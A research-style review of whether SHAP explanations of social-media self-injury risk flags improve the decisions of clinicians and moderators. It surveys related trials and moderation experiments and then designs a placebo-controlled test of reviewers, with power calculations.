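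Wrong predictions can greatly reduce clinicians' accuracy even when no explanation accompanies them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

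Most of the first ten flags a reviewer saw would be false alarms, though, so the reviewer would not get a reassuring run of correct suggestions. Over time, the reviewer may be more likely to stop taking flags seriously than to trust them too much. An explanation that lowered trust in bad flags without lowering it in good ones would help with both problems.

The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* finds that individual clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. Explanations often increased trust in very accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but not consistently. According to the review's preprint, only five studies measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together. Without all three, it is hard to tell whether an explanation failed because clinicians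 misunderstood it, ignored it, or were misled by it.

Explanations can fail to help because people don't always use them as intended. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe research with doctors and pharmacists in cancer care, some of whom skipped explanations that seemed redundant or slowed their work. Others read them mainly to confirm what they already thought. A reviewer who has decided that a user is at risk will find support for that view in most SHAP charts.

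### Bringing social media into the clinic

The experiments so far used medical data. Researchers have separately studied what clinicians would do with their patients' social media if the patients agreed to share it.

Yoo, Birnbaum and colleagues (2020) spent six months designing such a tool, which they describe in *Designing a Clinician-Facing Tool for Using Insights From Patients' Social Media Activity*. The team combined computing researchers with clinical researchers, including a psychiatrist and a psychologist, and focused on patients with schizophrenia who used Facebook. It went through three designs:

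1. A set of cards tracked treatment goals, with levels for depression, anxiety, social activity, alcohol and drug use. The clinical researchers found the information useful but wanted to see trends at a glance.
2. A chart showed the patient's current state and trend. The team concluded that changes since the last visit, without a chart, would fit better into a clinician's work.
3. A summary in plain text listed those changes, with contrasting colours.

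These clinicians wanted to compare a patient with the same patient a few weeks earlier, but an ordinary SHAP chart compares the patient's score with a base score. A developer could get closer to the comparison they wanted by using the score at the last visit as the base score and dividing the change since then among the new posts. That would also leave fewer items to explain.

#### What clinicians made of a prototype

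For *Clinician Perspectives on Using Computational Mental Health Insights From Patients' Social Media*, Yoo, Ernala and colleagues (2021) built the next prototype from real data, the Facebook archives of eight patients with mood disorders. They interviewed 15 psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers about it. The eight patients were the most active of 110 who had shared their data, and averaged about 7,100 posts and 21,000 messages. This is far more text than the three items of a typical user on De Kindertelefoon.

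The prototype placed the data beside questions from two standard clinical interviews. For example, it showed the number of posts a classifier had labelled as indicating depression beside a question about mood, and the number of posts written between midnight and 5 a.m. beside a question about sleep.

The clinicians mostly wanted to use the classifier's output to start conversations. If a patient denied suicidal thoughts but the classifier had picked out three posts, one psychiatrist would ask about them. Others thought the output could help patients who had trouble remembering when their symptoms began. Psychiatrists were also interested in checking for changes after adjusting a patient's medication.

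They also wanted to know when the algorithm fails. One asked whether a post about listening to dark music would count as a sign of low mood. Another would trust the patient's own account more than the Facebook data. An explanation for each post could show whether the post about dark music had raised the score.

The prototype hid the posts to protect the patients' privacy. The clinicians approved of this, yet several said they would want to read a post that the classifier had flagged as depressive or suicidal. SHAP can't resolve this conflict, because an attribution is nearly useless unless the clinician can see the post, which would expose the patient's text. Letting patients decide which posts to reveal seems the best compromise, although they could then hide important ones.

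Apart from the display, the clinicians worried that they would have extra work and that patients might post differently or feel watched once they knew a clinician could see their activity. One clinician pointed out that the patients whose accounts she trusted least would be the least likely to share their data. Another asked who would be responsible if a patient posted about an immediate crisis and nobody looked until the next appointment. A clearer explanation would make this problem slightly worse, because it would be harder to argue afterwards that the warning was unclear.

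#### Two randomised trials

Two trials have tested whether sharing such data improves treatment. In *Effect of Integrating Patient-Generated Digital Data Into Mental Health Therapy*, Merchant, Southwick and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 115 adults in outpatient therapy either to usual care or to receive, along with their therapists, regular summaries of their social media and other digital data. The summaries did not significantly improve the patients' quality of life.

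The Johns Hopkins trial by Miller and colleagues, published in November 2025, used richer data, which an app collected from the platforms that each patient had chosen. Before each visit, the clinician received a dashboard with three kinds of information:

- how often and when the patient had sent and received messages in the past week, and on which platforms
- the main themes of the messages, along with trends in the use of certain pronouns that may be related to mental health
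- short snippets chosen by an algorithm to represent those themes, which stayed hidden until the patient gave permission during the visit

Clinicians in the trial saw neither a risk score nor SHAP values, so the trial tested whether seeing a patient's digital activity helps them, not whether explaining a prediction does.

Miller and colleagues hoped that the dashboard would reveal problems earlier and improve the relationship between patient and clinician, and that better treatment and fewer symptoms would follow. Of the 97 patients randomised, 86 provided data for the analysis:

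| Average per patient | Dashboard | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with discussion of digital activity | 1.07 | 0.18 |
| Depression score (0 to 27, lower is better) | 8.67 | 9.56 |
| Patient's rating of the relationship | 51.2 | 52.2 |

Only the difference in discussion was significant. The extra discussion did not lead to more visits at which clinicians adjusted the treatment. After correction for differences between the patients, there were an estimated 0.41 fewer such visits with the dashboard, a difference well within the range of chance. Anxiety and general mental health did not differ between the groups either.

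Adjusting treatment more often would not necessarily have been better, just as accepting advice more often is not always better. But if a clinician learns something new and treats the patient as before, symptoms seem unlikely to improve, except perhaps through the conversation itself.

The trial can't rule out a useful effect, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in depression scores runs from 3.2 points better to 1.5 points worse. The team shortened the follow-up from a year to three months because of the pandemic. The treatment was also mild. Patients in the dashboard group had about eight visits on average, and digital activity came up at only one of them. Depression scores still did not differ among patients whose clinicians reported using the dashboard more than once, but that comparison included only 47 people.

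The unchanged ratings of the relationship are mildly reassuring, because patients could have resented the monitoring. However, privacy worries slowed recruitment, so these ratings come from the patients who minded the monitoring least.

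## Whether explanations help moderators

Moderators may judge hundreds of posts in a shift and often know nothing about the writers beyond their posts. They can also act on a flag without an explanation, so adding one is worthwhile only if it helps more than the flag alone.

### What a bare flag achieves

Milne, McCabe and Calvo (2019), in *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage*, studied automated flags on the forum of ReachOut.com, an Australian youth mental health service. The forum is for people aged 14 to 25 and is moderated by staff and young volunteers. A classifier sorted each new message into four levels. Moderators could leave green messages to the community and had to answer amber ones only if nobody else did. Red messages needed a reply as soon as possible, and crisis messages suggested that the writer or someone they knew was at risk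 of harm. A sidebar listed the amber, red and crisis messages that no moderator had answered yet. As Milne and colleagues describe it, the display showed each message's level but gave no reasons for it.

The study compared three periods: the four years before the launch, nearly four months in which moderators had the system but no guidance, and almost eleven months after a training session. It also applied the classifier to the old messages, so "crisis" means the same thing in all three periods.

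| | Before launch | After launch | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis messages answered | 80.6% | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| Median time to reply | 2 h 23 min | 47 min | 29 min |
| Red messages answered | 75.8% | 65.5% | 80.1% |
| Median time to reply | 2 h 10 min | 42 min | 26 min |
| Amber messages answered | 65.2% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Median time to reply | 2 h 9 min | 33 min | 30 min |
| Green messages answered | 33.6% | 21.6% | 44.1% |
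| Median time to reply | 38 min | 22 min | 33 min |

Moderators replied to crisis messages much faster after the training, but the share they answered barely changed. The median reply times include only messages that a moderator eventually answered. After the training, 59 of 320 crisis messages got no reply from a moderator, although a trainee or another member may have written back.

Milne and colleagues used regressions to separate the effect of the system from how busy the forum was and how many moderators were active. Neither the system nor the training significantly predicted the share of crisis messages answered. The paper is inconsistent about the speed of replies to crisis messages. According to the abstract, the system made no significant contribution, but according to the results section, the period had a significant effect (P = 0.001).

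A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. New volunteers joined around the time of the training, for example, though the largest drop in reply times came before they arrived. The system gave moderators no reason to hurry with green messages, yet replies to those also became 42% faster after the launch, so something else was probably speeding up the moderators as well. But after the training, replies to green messages were only 12% faster than before the launch, compared with 80% for crisis messages. More volunteers alone would not easily produce that pattern, so the system probably helped.

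The system could also do harm if moderators came to rely on the sidebar and overlooked urgent messages missing from it. Milne and colleagues therefore tuned the classifier to miss as few urgent messages as possible, and let ordinary members add messages to the list. They did not measure whether the faster replies made anyone feel better.

### Tagged phrases save about a second

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested explanations on 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat. Each moderator judged whether 2,400 English posts broke the platform's rules, in three conditions with 800 posts each:

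- the post alone
- the post with a general description of the rule it supposedly broke
- the post with tagged phrases, which showed how particular words broke the rule

If a post compared a nationality to an animal, for instance, one tag would mark the nationality as the target and another would mark the comparison as dehumanising. The order of the conditions varied between moderators, and every block of posts appeared in every condition, so differences in difficulty between the posts don't explain the results.

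| | General rule | Tagged phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 s | −1.34 s |
| Moderators who became faster | 5 | 9 |
| No significant change | 13 | 13 |
| Moderators who became slower | 7 | 3 |
| Used the explanations consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Looked at them only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Ignored them | 12% | 8% |

Showing moderators the general rule did not change their average time per post. The tagged phrases cut the usual 18.14 seconds by 7.4%, or about 18 minutes over 800 posts. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, and 84% of the moderators preferred the tagged phrases.

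All three moderators who were slower with the tags had started with that condition. Nearly half of the 25 moderators said the posts differed from those they usually moderate, so some may still have been getting used to the material. A forum that tried a new display for only a few days could wrongly conclude, for the same reason, that it wastes time.

The explanations were better than a real system would have produced at the time. Calabrese and colleagues used tags written by people because they wanted to know whether good explanations help, and the best available model had an F1 score of only about 53%. They also added some errors on purpose. In each condition, 10% of the posts were harmless and another 10% broke the rules but, if the condition included explanations, had a wrong one. The other 80% had correct explanations in those conditions.

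Even the wrong explanations did not significantly lower accuracy. This is reassuring, but the moderators knew the policy well and could check the short posts themselves. Several said they still had to read the whole post for context.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit SHAP could provide. A tag shows where the problem is and labels its type, such as "dehumanising comparison". SHAP can highlight the same words, but it can't add the label. The experiment had no condition with plain highlighting, so the 1.34-second benefit may come mostly from the labels. The experiment also didn't test explanations of a model's reasoning, because the tags came from human annotators.

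### Slower but more accurate

In *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), explanations had the opposite effect on speed. The team asked 454 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to act as moderators and judge 30 posts. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. To find the hard posts, the researchers started with ones that a classifier had got wrong.

Some workers saw no explanation, and some saw only the name of the group the post supposedly targeted. The others saw a short text, written by either GPT-3.5 or the researchers, that described the stereotype the post implied or explained why the post was harmless.

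The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts and by 4.7 points overall. GPT-3.5's explanations raised it by only 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts. The median time per post rose from 10.6 seconds without an explanation to about 15 seconds with any of the three kinds.

Workers who saw only the name of a group took about as long as those who read a whole sentence, but were more likely to find the task mentally demanding (56%, against 41% with either kind of full explanation). Zhang and colleagues suspect that the name made people think without helping them reach an answer. A SHAP bar could easily have the same effect, because it shows a moderator that a post affected the prediction but not why.

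The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. Only six of GPT-3.5's ten explanations for the subtly toxic posts were correct. For one toxic post that GPT-3.5 explained as harmless, 39.8% of workers who saw the explanation judged it correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation. The researchers' explanations were always correct, so their gain of 7.2 points is probably close to the most this format could achieve on these posts.

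The two experiments are compatible. The tags showed professionals which words broke a policy they already knew, which saved them some searching. Zhang and colleagues' explanations led untrained people to reconsider posts they would otherwise have misjudged, which takes time. For a flag on a teenager's account, a better decision would be worth a few extra seconds.

### Helping moderators find what to read

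Some newer systems are designed to show reviewers useful evidence instead of explaining the model. *CST* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ranks whole discussions by risk and then selects a few messages from each one. It groups related messages and picks from each group in turn, because selecting only the riskiest messages could fill the list with versions of the same insult. It also links each message to its place in the thread, because a reply such as "I agree" could support either an insult or someone objecting to it.

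In a user study, reviewers needed at least 27.3% less time with the grouped messages than with a reference display, and at least 94.7% of their decisions were correct. The saving is much larger than the one at Snapchat, and picking messages from a long discussion resembles reading a user's history more than judging a single post does. But the system looks for insults, hate speech and scams, which a reviewer can often recognise on sight, whereas a reply about sleeping badly is unclear evidence of risk even when it is listed first.

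Grouping could still be useful for histories of 20 or 30 items. It would keep repeated posts about the same worry together, whereas SHAP splits the credit among them. Grouping doesn't require SHAP. Wang and colleagues define evidence as the original messages and their locations, not the model's reasons.

#### What the score leaves out

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, argue that a reviewer often needs information that the model's recommendation doesn't already reflect, and that restating the model's reasoning is less useful. They define the value of a signal *S*, given a recommendation *Z*, as the improvement in the best decision that someone could make:

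$$\text{value of } S = \mathbb{E}[\text{best payoff given } S \text{ and } Z] - \mathbb{E}[\text{best payoff given } Z]$$

Suppose a system flags 100 users, of whom 10 will later disclose SIB. A supportive message to one of those 10 earns 10 points, and a message to anyone else loses 1 point. With only the flags, the best policy is to write to everyone, for 100 − 90 = 10 points. Suppose the moderator then learns that 50 of the 100 have only comforted other people, and that just one of those 50 will disclose. Writing only to the other 50 reaches nine who will disclose and 41 who won't, for 90 − 41 = 49 points. This signal therefore adds 39 points.

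A SHAP chart might show this pattern if all the long bars belonged to kind replies. A line of text such as "this user has written only replies" would also show much of it, without any attributions.

There is also a theoretical limit to what SHAP can add. If the score were the exact probability of disclosure given everything in the posts, nothing else computed from those posts, including SHAP values, could improve the decision whether to write to a user, as long as the value of writing depended only on whether the user will disclose. EARLY-SIB's scores are far from exact, so its attributions could still help. But this limit is a reason to look first at information the model did not receive, such as the message a user was replying to or what a moderator remembers about the user.

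Guo and colleagues trained a language model to find such signals and report that it improved people's decisions in a content-moderation experiment. They also cite a meta-analysis in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studied people who report illegal content under the European Union's Digital Services Act. It tested "Evaluative AI", which usually means showing evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. This helped participants decide correctly when the AI was wrong but did not reliably improve their written reasons. Although the participants acted as ordinary users, not moderators, the result gives some support to showing moderators the items that count against a flag.

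### Judging a post and reviewing a person

None of these experiments asked moderators to decide whether a person might be at risk, which differs from judging a post in several ways:

| | Hate speech in a post | Risk flag on a user |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A written policy | A judgement about how worried to be |
| Evidence | Usually in the post | Spread over a history and other people's threads |
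| Correct flags | 90% in the Snapchat experiment | About 10% for EARLY-SIB |
| Usual action | Remove the post or leave it up | Keep an eye on the user, write to them or get help |
| Later feedback | Appeals can reveal mistakes | Often none |

Tags work in large part because there is a written policy to apply. Once a moderator has seen the target and the dehumanising comparison, they have little left to decide. Forums may have protocols for users who seem to be at risk, but no rule sets how many posts about dreading school amount to a risk. SHAP can highlight those posts, but the moderator still has to decide what they mean.

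Wrong explanations are more dangerous when the evidence is spread across many items. A Snapchat moderator could read the whole post in seconds and notice a bad tag, but a moderator with 30 items to read may open only the three with the longest bars, and so cannot notice what the chart left out. The unchanged accuracy at Snapchat is therefore poor evidence that SHAP would be harmless for long histories, though it is somewhat better evidence for short ones.

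The difference in how often the flags are right matters just as much. At Snapchat, a moderator who agreed with every flag would have been right 90% of the time, so trusting the system too much would have led to few mistakes. With EARLY-SIB, agreeing with every flag would lead mostly to unnecessary interventions.

The actions also differ in how reversible they are and how long they take. A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, but a message telling a teenager that the moderators are worried about them can't be taken back once it's read. Saving a second per decision matters when a platform reviews posts in bulk, but it matters little when a careful private message takes minutes to write.

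An explanation might help moderators more with writing to the user. "You wrote that school has been too much lately" is a much better opening than "our system flagged your account". But a moderator who quotes an old reply from someone else's thread could make the user feel watched. Hate speech experiments can't settle this, because their participants don't have to write to the person who posted.

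Moderators would also find it hard to learn from experience. If a flagged user gets a kind message and never discloses SIB, the flag may have been wrong or the message may have helped. Hate speech moderators at least see some of their mistakes when users appeal.

A few findings probably carry over. Moderators will likely ignore a standard sentence such as "this user's activity resembles that of users at risk", much as the Snapchat moderators mostly ignored the general rule. They will need time to get used to a new display, and some will find it more useful than others. Wrong explanations will probably mislead some moderators, as they misled the crowdworkers. Clinicians also often follow wrong advice. The 7.4% saving and the 7.2-point gain in accuracy should not carry over, because both depended on explanations that people wrote for single posts.

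The ReachOut result might apply to posts in which someone openly says they are in distress, since those need a quick answer. It is less relevant to EARLY-SIB, which flags people before they have disclosed anything. In those cases there may be no message to reply to, so it is unclear what a faster response would mean.

### Who answers the flags?

Reviewers can act on a flag only if they have time for it and a way to reach the person. The best recent figures come from private conversations with chatbots, where, unlike on social media, no other users can notice a problem or reply.

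*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) studied Sona, a mental health chatbot backed by a team of clinicians. The second phase included 650 American adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. The clinicians got an alert when someone reported thoughts of death or self-harm on a questionnaire, or when a language model found signs of suicidal thoughts in a conversation.

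Over 30 days, 172 participants triggered 284 alerts. The clinicians first attempted contact after 11.5 minutes on average, but they reached only 73 of the 172 people, and the other 99 never responded.

The clinicians completed 71 risk assessments with the people they reached. Thirty were negative, 40 indicated some recent or past risk but no current suicidal thoughts, and in one, the person reported current suicidal thoughts. That person had also triggered an alert a month earlier, but the clinicians could not reach them by phone, email or text. After the second alert, the person answered a text, and a clinician arranged for someone to check on them in person.

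On a separate set of test conversations, the language model caught all 58 that experts had labelled as showing active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged only two of 309 others. Detection was therefore not the main obstacle, and explaining the alerts better would not have made anyone pick up the phone.

A different way of contacting people might have reached more of them. In the first phase, the clinicians phoned people and emailed those who didn't answer, reaching 25 of 81. They added text messages in the second phase, and these accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts. The two phases had different participants, so the higher success rate in the second may have other causes. But 55 of the 99 people the clinicians never reached kept talking to the chatbot, so a message inside the app might have reached some of them.

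That is mildly encouraging for anonymous forums, where a private message is often the only option, but forums are worse off in other respects. Sona's users had agreed to take part in a study and provided an emergency contact, and the app had notified them that someone might call. Several of the seven people interviewed were still surprised by the call, though they generally appreciated it. A teenager who has never heard of the risk score would presumably be more surprised and might not appreciate being contacted.

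The largest platforms have far more people at risk than human reviewers can handle. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With 900 million users, that would be 1.35 million people a week. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each person, the work would take about 2,800 full-time staff.

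The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" of reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that a small team reviews conversations in which users plan to harm others. When users express suicidal intent, it describes an automated response in which ChatGPT directs them to professional help and crisis lines. SHAP explanations can't help moderators with cases that no human reviews.

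A forum the size of De Kindertelefoon's is more manageable. Reviewing all 2,016 users whom EARLY-SIB would flag would take 168 hours at five minutes each. Even if the savings from the other studies applied here, they would free up about 12 hours (at Snapchat's 7.4%) or about 46 (at CST's 27.3%). If the moderators had time for only 200 users, they could start with the highest scores, and explanations would have to help them choose better than the scores alone.

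Having enough moderators may matter more than giving them SHAP explanations. In the ReachOut study, the number of active moderators was the strongest predictor of whether a crisis message got a reply. Milne and colleagues warn that their method may exaggerate this effect, since a message can't get a reply unless a moderator is active. Even so, a forum that can't afford both SHAP charts and more moderators should probably choose more moderators.

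## Designing a test of whether explanations improve decisions

No one seems to have directly tested whether SHAP helps people act on a risk score from social media. A search of preprints, PubMed and the wider web in December 2026 found no experiment that showed clinicians or moderators an attribution for each post and then measured their decisions. The search was brief, so it may have missed one.

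*Dual-mode explanations for suicide risk detection in online mental health support* (Munz, Segal and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether explanations improve decisions. Its system combined SHAP with three other attribution methods to highlight messages in chats, and used a language model to link those messages to psychological risk categories. Helpline counsellors found the explanations more helpful and easier to understand with the categories, and no more mentally demanding. But these are opinions about a display, and clinicians' opinions have been a poor guide to their decisions.

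Healio's *Features of suicide risk flags detected via machine learning* (2020) reports that most clinicians in one study said flags in medical records influenced them, and that the highlighted features mattered more than the flag alone. The features are therefore worth testing, but the clinicians' behaviour was self-reported.

### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Fraud review is the closest precedent. An analyst gets a score from a model, looks through a customer's details and history, and has to decide quickly whether to let a payment through. Two experiments tested SHAP on this task with the same three professional analysts, online retailer and deployed model, but reached different conclusions.

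*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) comes mainly from researchers at Feedzai, the company behind TimeSHAP. The study used transactions whose scores were too uncertain for automatic approval or rejection, sampled so that half were fraudulent. The analysts first judged 200 transactions from the data alone, then 200 with the model's score, and finally 300 with each of three explanation methods. Each method listed the six features with the largest contributions, shown in red or green.

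In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 transactions per arm and the real fraud rate of 15%. Analysts could now escalate a transaction to a senior colleague as well as approve or decline it. The team also added two placebo arms. One highlighted random features from the model, and the other highlighted irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

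| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Frauds caught, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Frauds caught, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 s |
| Data, score and random features | not tested | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 s |

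In the first experiment, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and SHAP seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score improved accuracy, and adding SHAP took more time without improving it further. Analysts with SHAP were more likely to rate their information as high quality (64%, against 54% with the score alone), but they were about as accurate with random features as with SHAP.

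#### Why the conclusions differ

The fraud rate is probably a large part of the reason. Approving 80% of transactions is sensible if 15% are fraudulent, but if half are fraudulent, it misses at least 60% of the frauds. Jesus and colleagues' analysts were experienced and may have brought their usual expectations to a sample where they were wrong.

With 15% fraud, approving everything would be 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts managed in any arm. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also changed the measure of success, to the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the transaction's value and a wrongly blocked customer as a loss of 0.8 times the value. On this measure, approving everything would lose about 13% if frauds and honest purchases had the same average value. The analysts lost 8.9% with the score, 9.7%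 with SHAP and 9.0% with random features, and none of these differences was significant.

The two experiments also conflict less than they seem to, because neither showed that explanations improve on a score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the gain from explanations in the earlier experiment as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran it, report that it was not. They had sized their explanation arms to detect differences of 15 percentage points, and SHAP's gain over the score alone was 8.7 points.

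The second experiment doesn't show that SHAP is useless either. Each arm contained only about 75 frauds. The share caught was 11 points lower with SHAP than with the score alone, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 27 points lower to 5 points higher. Analysts also saw the arms in sequence, starting with the data alone, then the score, then SHAP and the other explanations, and finally the placebos. The share of transactions they approved rose from 72% in the first arm to 86% in the last, so some of the differences may come from practice or boredom.

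The slowdown with SHAP is hard to interpret because the study's method adds ten minutes for every escalated transaction, and analysts escalated 3.2% of transactions with SHAP and 2.2% without it. If the published averages include the added time, it accounts for about 6 of SHAP's 16 extra seconds. Since escalating a user who needs help is worth ten minutes, a forum should measure reading time separately from escalation time.

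### The four arms

A forum could adapt the second experiment with four displays of the same flagged users:

| Arm | What the reviewer sees | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's history | |
| 2 | The history and the score | Arm 1, for the effect of the score |
| 3 | The history, the score and SHAP | Arm 2, for the effect of adding an explanation |
| 4 | The history, the score and randomly chosen highlights | Arm 3, for the effect of what the explanation contains |

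Arm 4, which uses random highlights, tests whether any benefit from SHAP comes from the attributions themselves. Coloured bars might make reviewers slow down and read more carefully, wherever the bars are placed. If random highlights work as well as SHAP, the forum can skip the attributions and ask reviewers to take their time.

The bars in arms 3 and 4 have to look alike. The simplest way to do this is to shuffle the user's real SHAP values among the items, so that the placebo has the same numbers, colours and total. Shuffling changes nothing for a user with one item, and it works poorly for very short histories, where the top item often stays on top by chance. The experiment should therefore leave out single-item users and report results for long histories separately.

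Arm 1 matters because an explanation may add little to the effect of a score. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that an explanation did not significantly increase adherence to an AI's suggestion, possibly because the suggestion alone had persuaded most participants.

### Running it

1. Researchers rerun the model on old histories, using a version that was not trained on those users, and freeze each history when the score first passes the threshold. Otherwise reviewers might learn to recognise SIB users by where their histories end.
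2. They assign cases to arms at random, so that every case appears in every arm but no reviewer sees the same user twice.
3. Reviewers work through the arms in blocks, in an order that varies between reviewers. They practise first, and the analysis drops the first few judgements in each block. Calabrese and colleagues dropped the first 20 at Snapchat.
4. For each user, the reviewer either dismisses the flag or escalates it to a colleague who would decide about contact. The reviewer also records a confidence rating and the items that mattered most.
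5. Reviewers get no feedback until the end. This is unrealistic for fraud analysts, who learn about their mistakes at work, but fairly realistic for a forum.

With blocks, a reviewer who sees the random highlights first may decide that all highlights are worthless and ignore the real ones later. Comparing only each reviewer's first explanation block would help reveal this effect, but with less data.

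#### Including the model's mistakes

Any sample of EARLY-SIB's flags will include many false alarms, which researchers should sort by cause before the experiment starts. SHAP could help a reviewer dismiss a flag that depends on the title of someone else's thread, but it might not help with one that depends on an old post about a problem the user has since solved.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* offers a precedent for measuring the effects of good and bad advice separately. Each participant with AI help saw two illegal posts, one with correct advice and one with a deliberate error. The error was a plausible but wrong law, a law that was too broad, or an irrelevant law.

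The model also fails to flag some SIB users. A separate block could show reviewers some of these users with their low scores, to test whether a low score reassures those who would otherwise have worried. The main analysis is about flags, so it should exclude these cases.

### Four outcomes, kept apart

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Correct escalations | Share of true cases that reviewers escalate |
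| False alarms dismissed | Share of false alarms that reviewers dismiss |
| Time | Seconds from opening the history to the decision |
| Over-reliance | False alarms that reviewers escalate with the score or explanation, beyond the share they escalate from the history alone |

Overall accuracy would hide what matters, because a reviewer could score 90% by dismissing every flag.

Suppose SHAP raises the share of true cases that reviewers escalate from 60% to 70%, but also raises the share of false alarms they escalate from 40% to 45%. If 100 of 1,000 flags are true cases, reviewers would escalate 10 more true cases and 45 more false alarms. Whether 4.5 unnecessary escalations per extra true case is acceptable depends on what an escalation involves. The forum should decide this before it sees the results, just as the retailer could put a price on a missed fraud.

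Measuring over-reliance requires a comparison with arm 1 because some false alarms look worrying even without a score. A reviewer who escalates one of these makes a mistake, but not necessarily because they trusted the model.

### How many true cases?

Suppose reviewers escalate 60% of true cases with the score alone, and researchers want to detect a rise to 70%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the power of the test) with a 5% significance level. The approximate number of true cases per arm is

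$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3]}{(0.7 - 0.6)^2} \approx 353$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The square brackets contain the variances of the two yes-or-no outcomes, and the denominator is the squared difference. Halving the difference to 5 points would roughly quadruple the required sample size.

With a precision of 0.10, getting 353 true cases in each arm requires about 3,530 flagged users per arm. If each user appears in only one arm, two arms need about 7,000 users and four need 14,000. De Kindertelefoon's whole forum yields about 2,000 flagged users, of whom 202 are true cases. Splitting those between two arms would give the experiment only a 32% chance of detecting the rise. The experiment could reliably detect a rise to about 78%, but a bar chart seems unlikely to have an effect that large.

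A null result from such an experiment would be very weak evidence that explanations don't improve decisions. Researchers can improve the experiment in two ways without collecting more cases, but both have drawbacks.

#### Enriching the case set

The test could include every true case with more than one item, but only some of the false alarms. If a quarter of the 202 true cases have a single item, as a quarter of all users on the forum do, about 150 remain. Adding 350 randomly chosen false alarms gives a set of 500 in which 30% are true. Reviewers would then read about 1,000 fewer false alarms than if all of them were included.

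The shares of true cases escalated and false alarms dismissed need no correction for the enriched sampling, because each concerns only one class. Precision must be corrected because it depends on the mix of both classes. If reviewers escalate 70% of true cases and 40% of false alarms, 43% of their escalations in the enriched set will be correct. On the forum, precision falls to 16%, because each sampled false alarm represents about 3.9 real ones.

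Weighting can't correct for how enrichment changes reviewers' behavior. If they notice that true cases are common, they may escalate more readily, and the fraud experiments suggest that an unfamiliar base rate can distort the result. A short block with the real 10% share of true cases would be a sensible way to check whether the pattern holds. If it doesn't, the figures from the enriched set shouldn't guide a decision about the forum.

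#### Several reviewers per case

The other way is to have several people judge the same user. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used this kind of design, with eight clinicians, 40 patient records and three conditions: no AI, AI alone, and AI with an explanation.

Extra readings of one case are worth less than new cases, because reviewers tend to agree about the obvious ones. If each case appears in only one arm, *k* readings of it are worth

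$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent readings, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two reviewers' verdicts on the same case. With three reviewers and a correlation of 0.3, that is 1.9 readings instead of 3. Showing every case in every arm avoids most of this loss, because a difficult case is then difficult in all the arms.

The number of reviewers is a harder problem than the number of cases. The ultrasound experiment found that explanations help some people and harm others. If SHAP's effect varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of 10 points, then with three reviewers this variation alone gives the average effect a standard error of 5.8 points. Detecting a 10-point rise with 80% power requires a total standard error of at most 3.6 points, so no number of cases would be enough. The fraud experiments could therefore provide some evidence about their three analysts, but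 not much about analysts in general.

With 24 reviewers, the same source contributes 2.0 points, and about 525 readings of true cases per arm would bring the total down to 3.6. Reading each of the 150 true cases four times in each arm would give 600 readings. Each reviewer would then judge about 333 users, which would take 17 hours at three minutes per user, spread over several weeks.

The analysis has to take account of both reviewers and cases. A mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates the average effect while letting individuals differ, could take this form:

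$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{escalate}) = \beta_{\text{arm}} + u_{\text{reviewer}} + w_{\text{reviewer, arm}} + c_{\text{case}}$$

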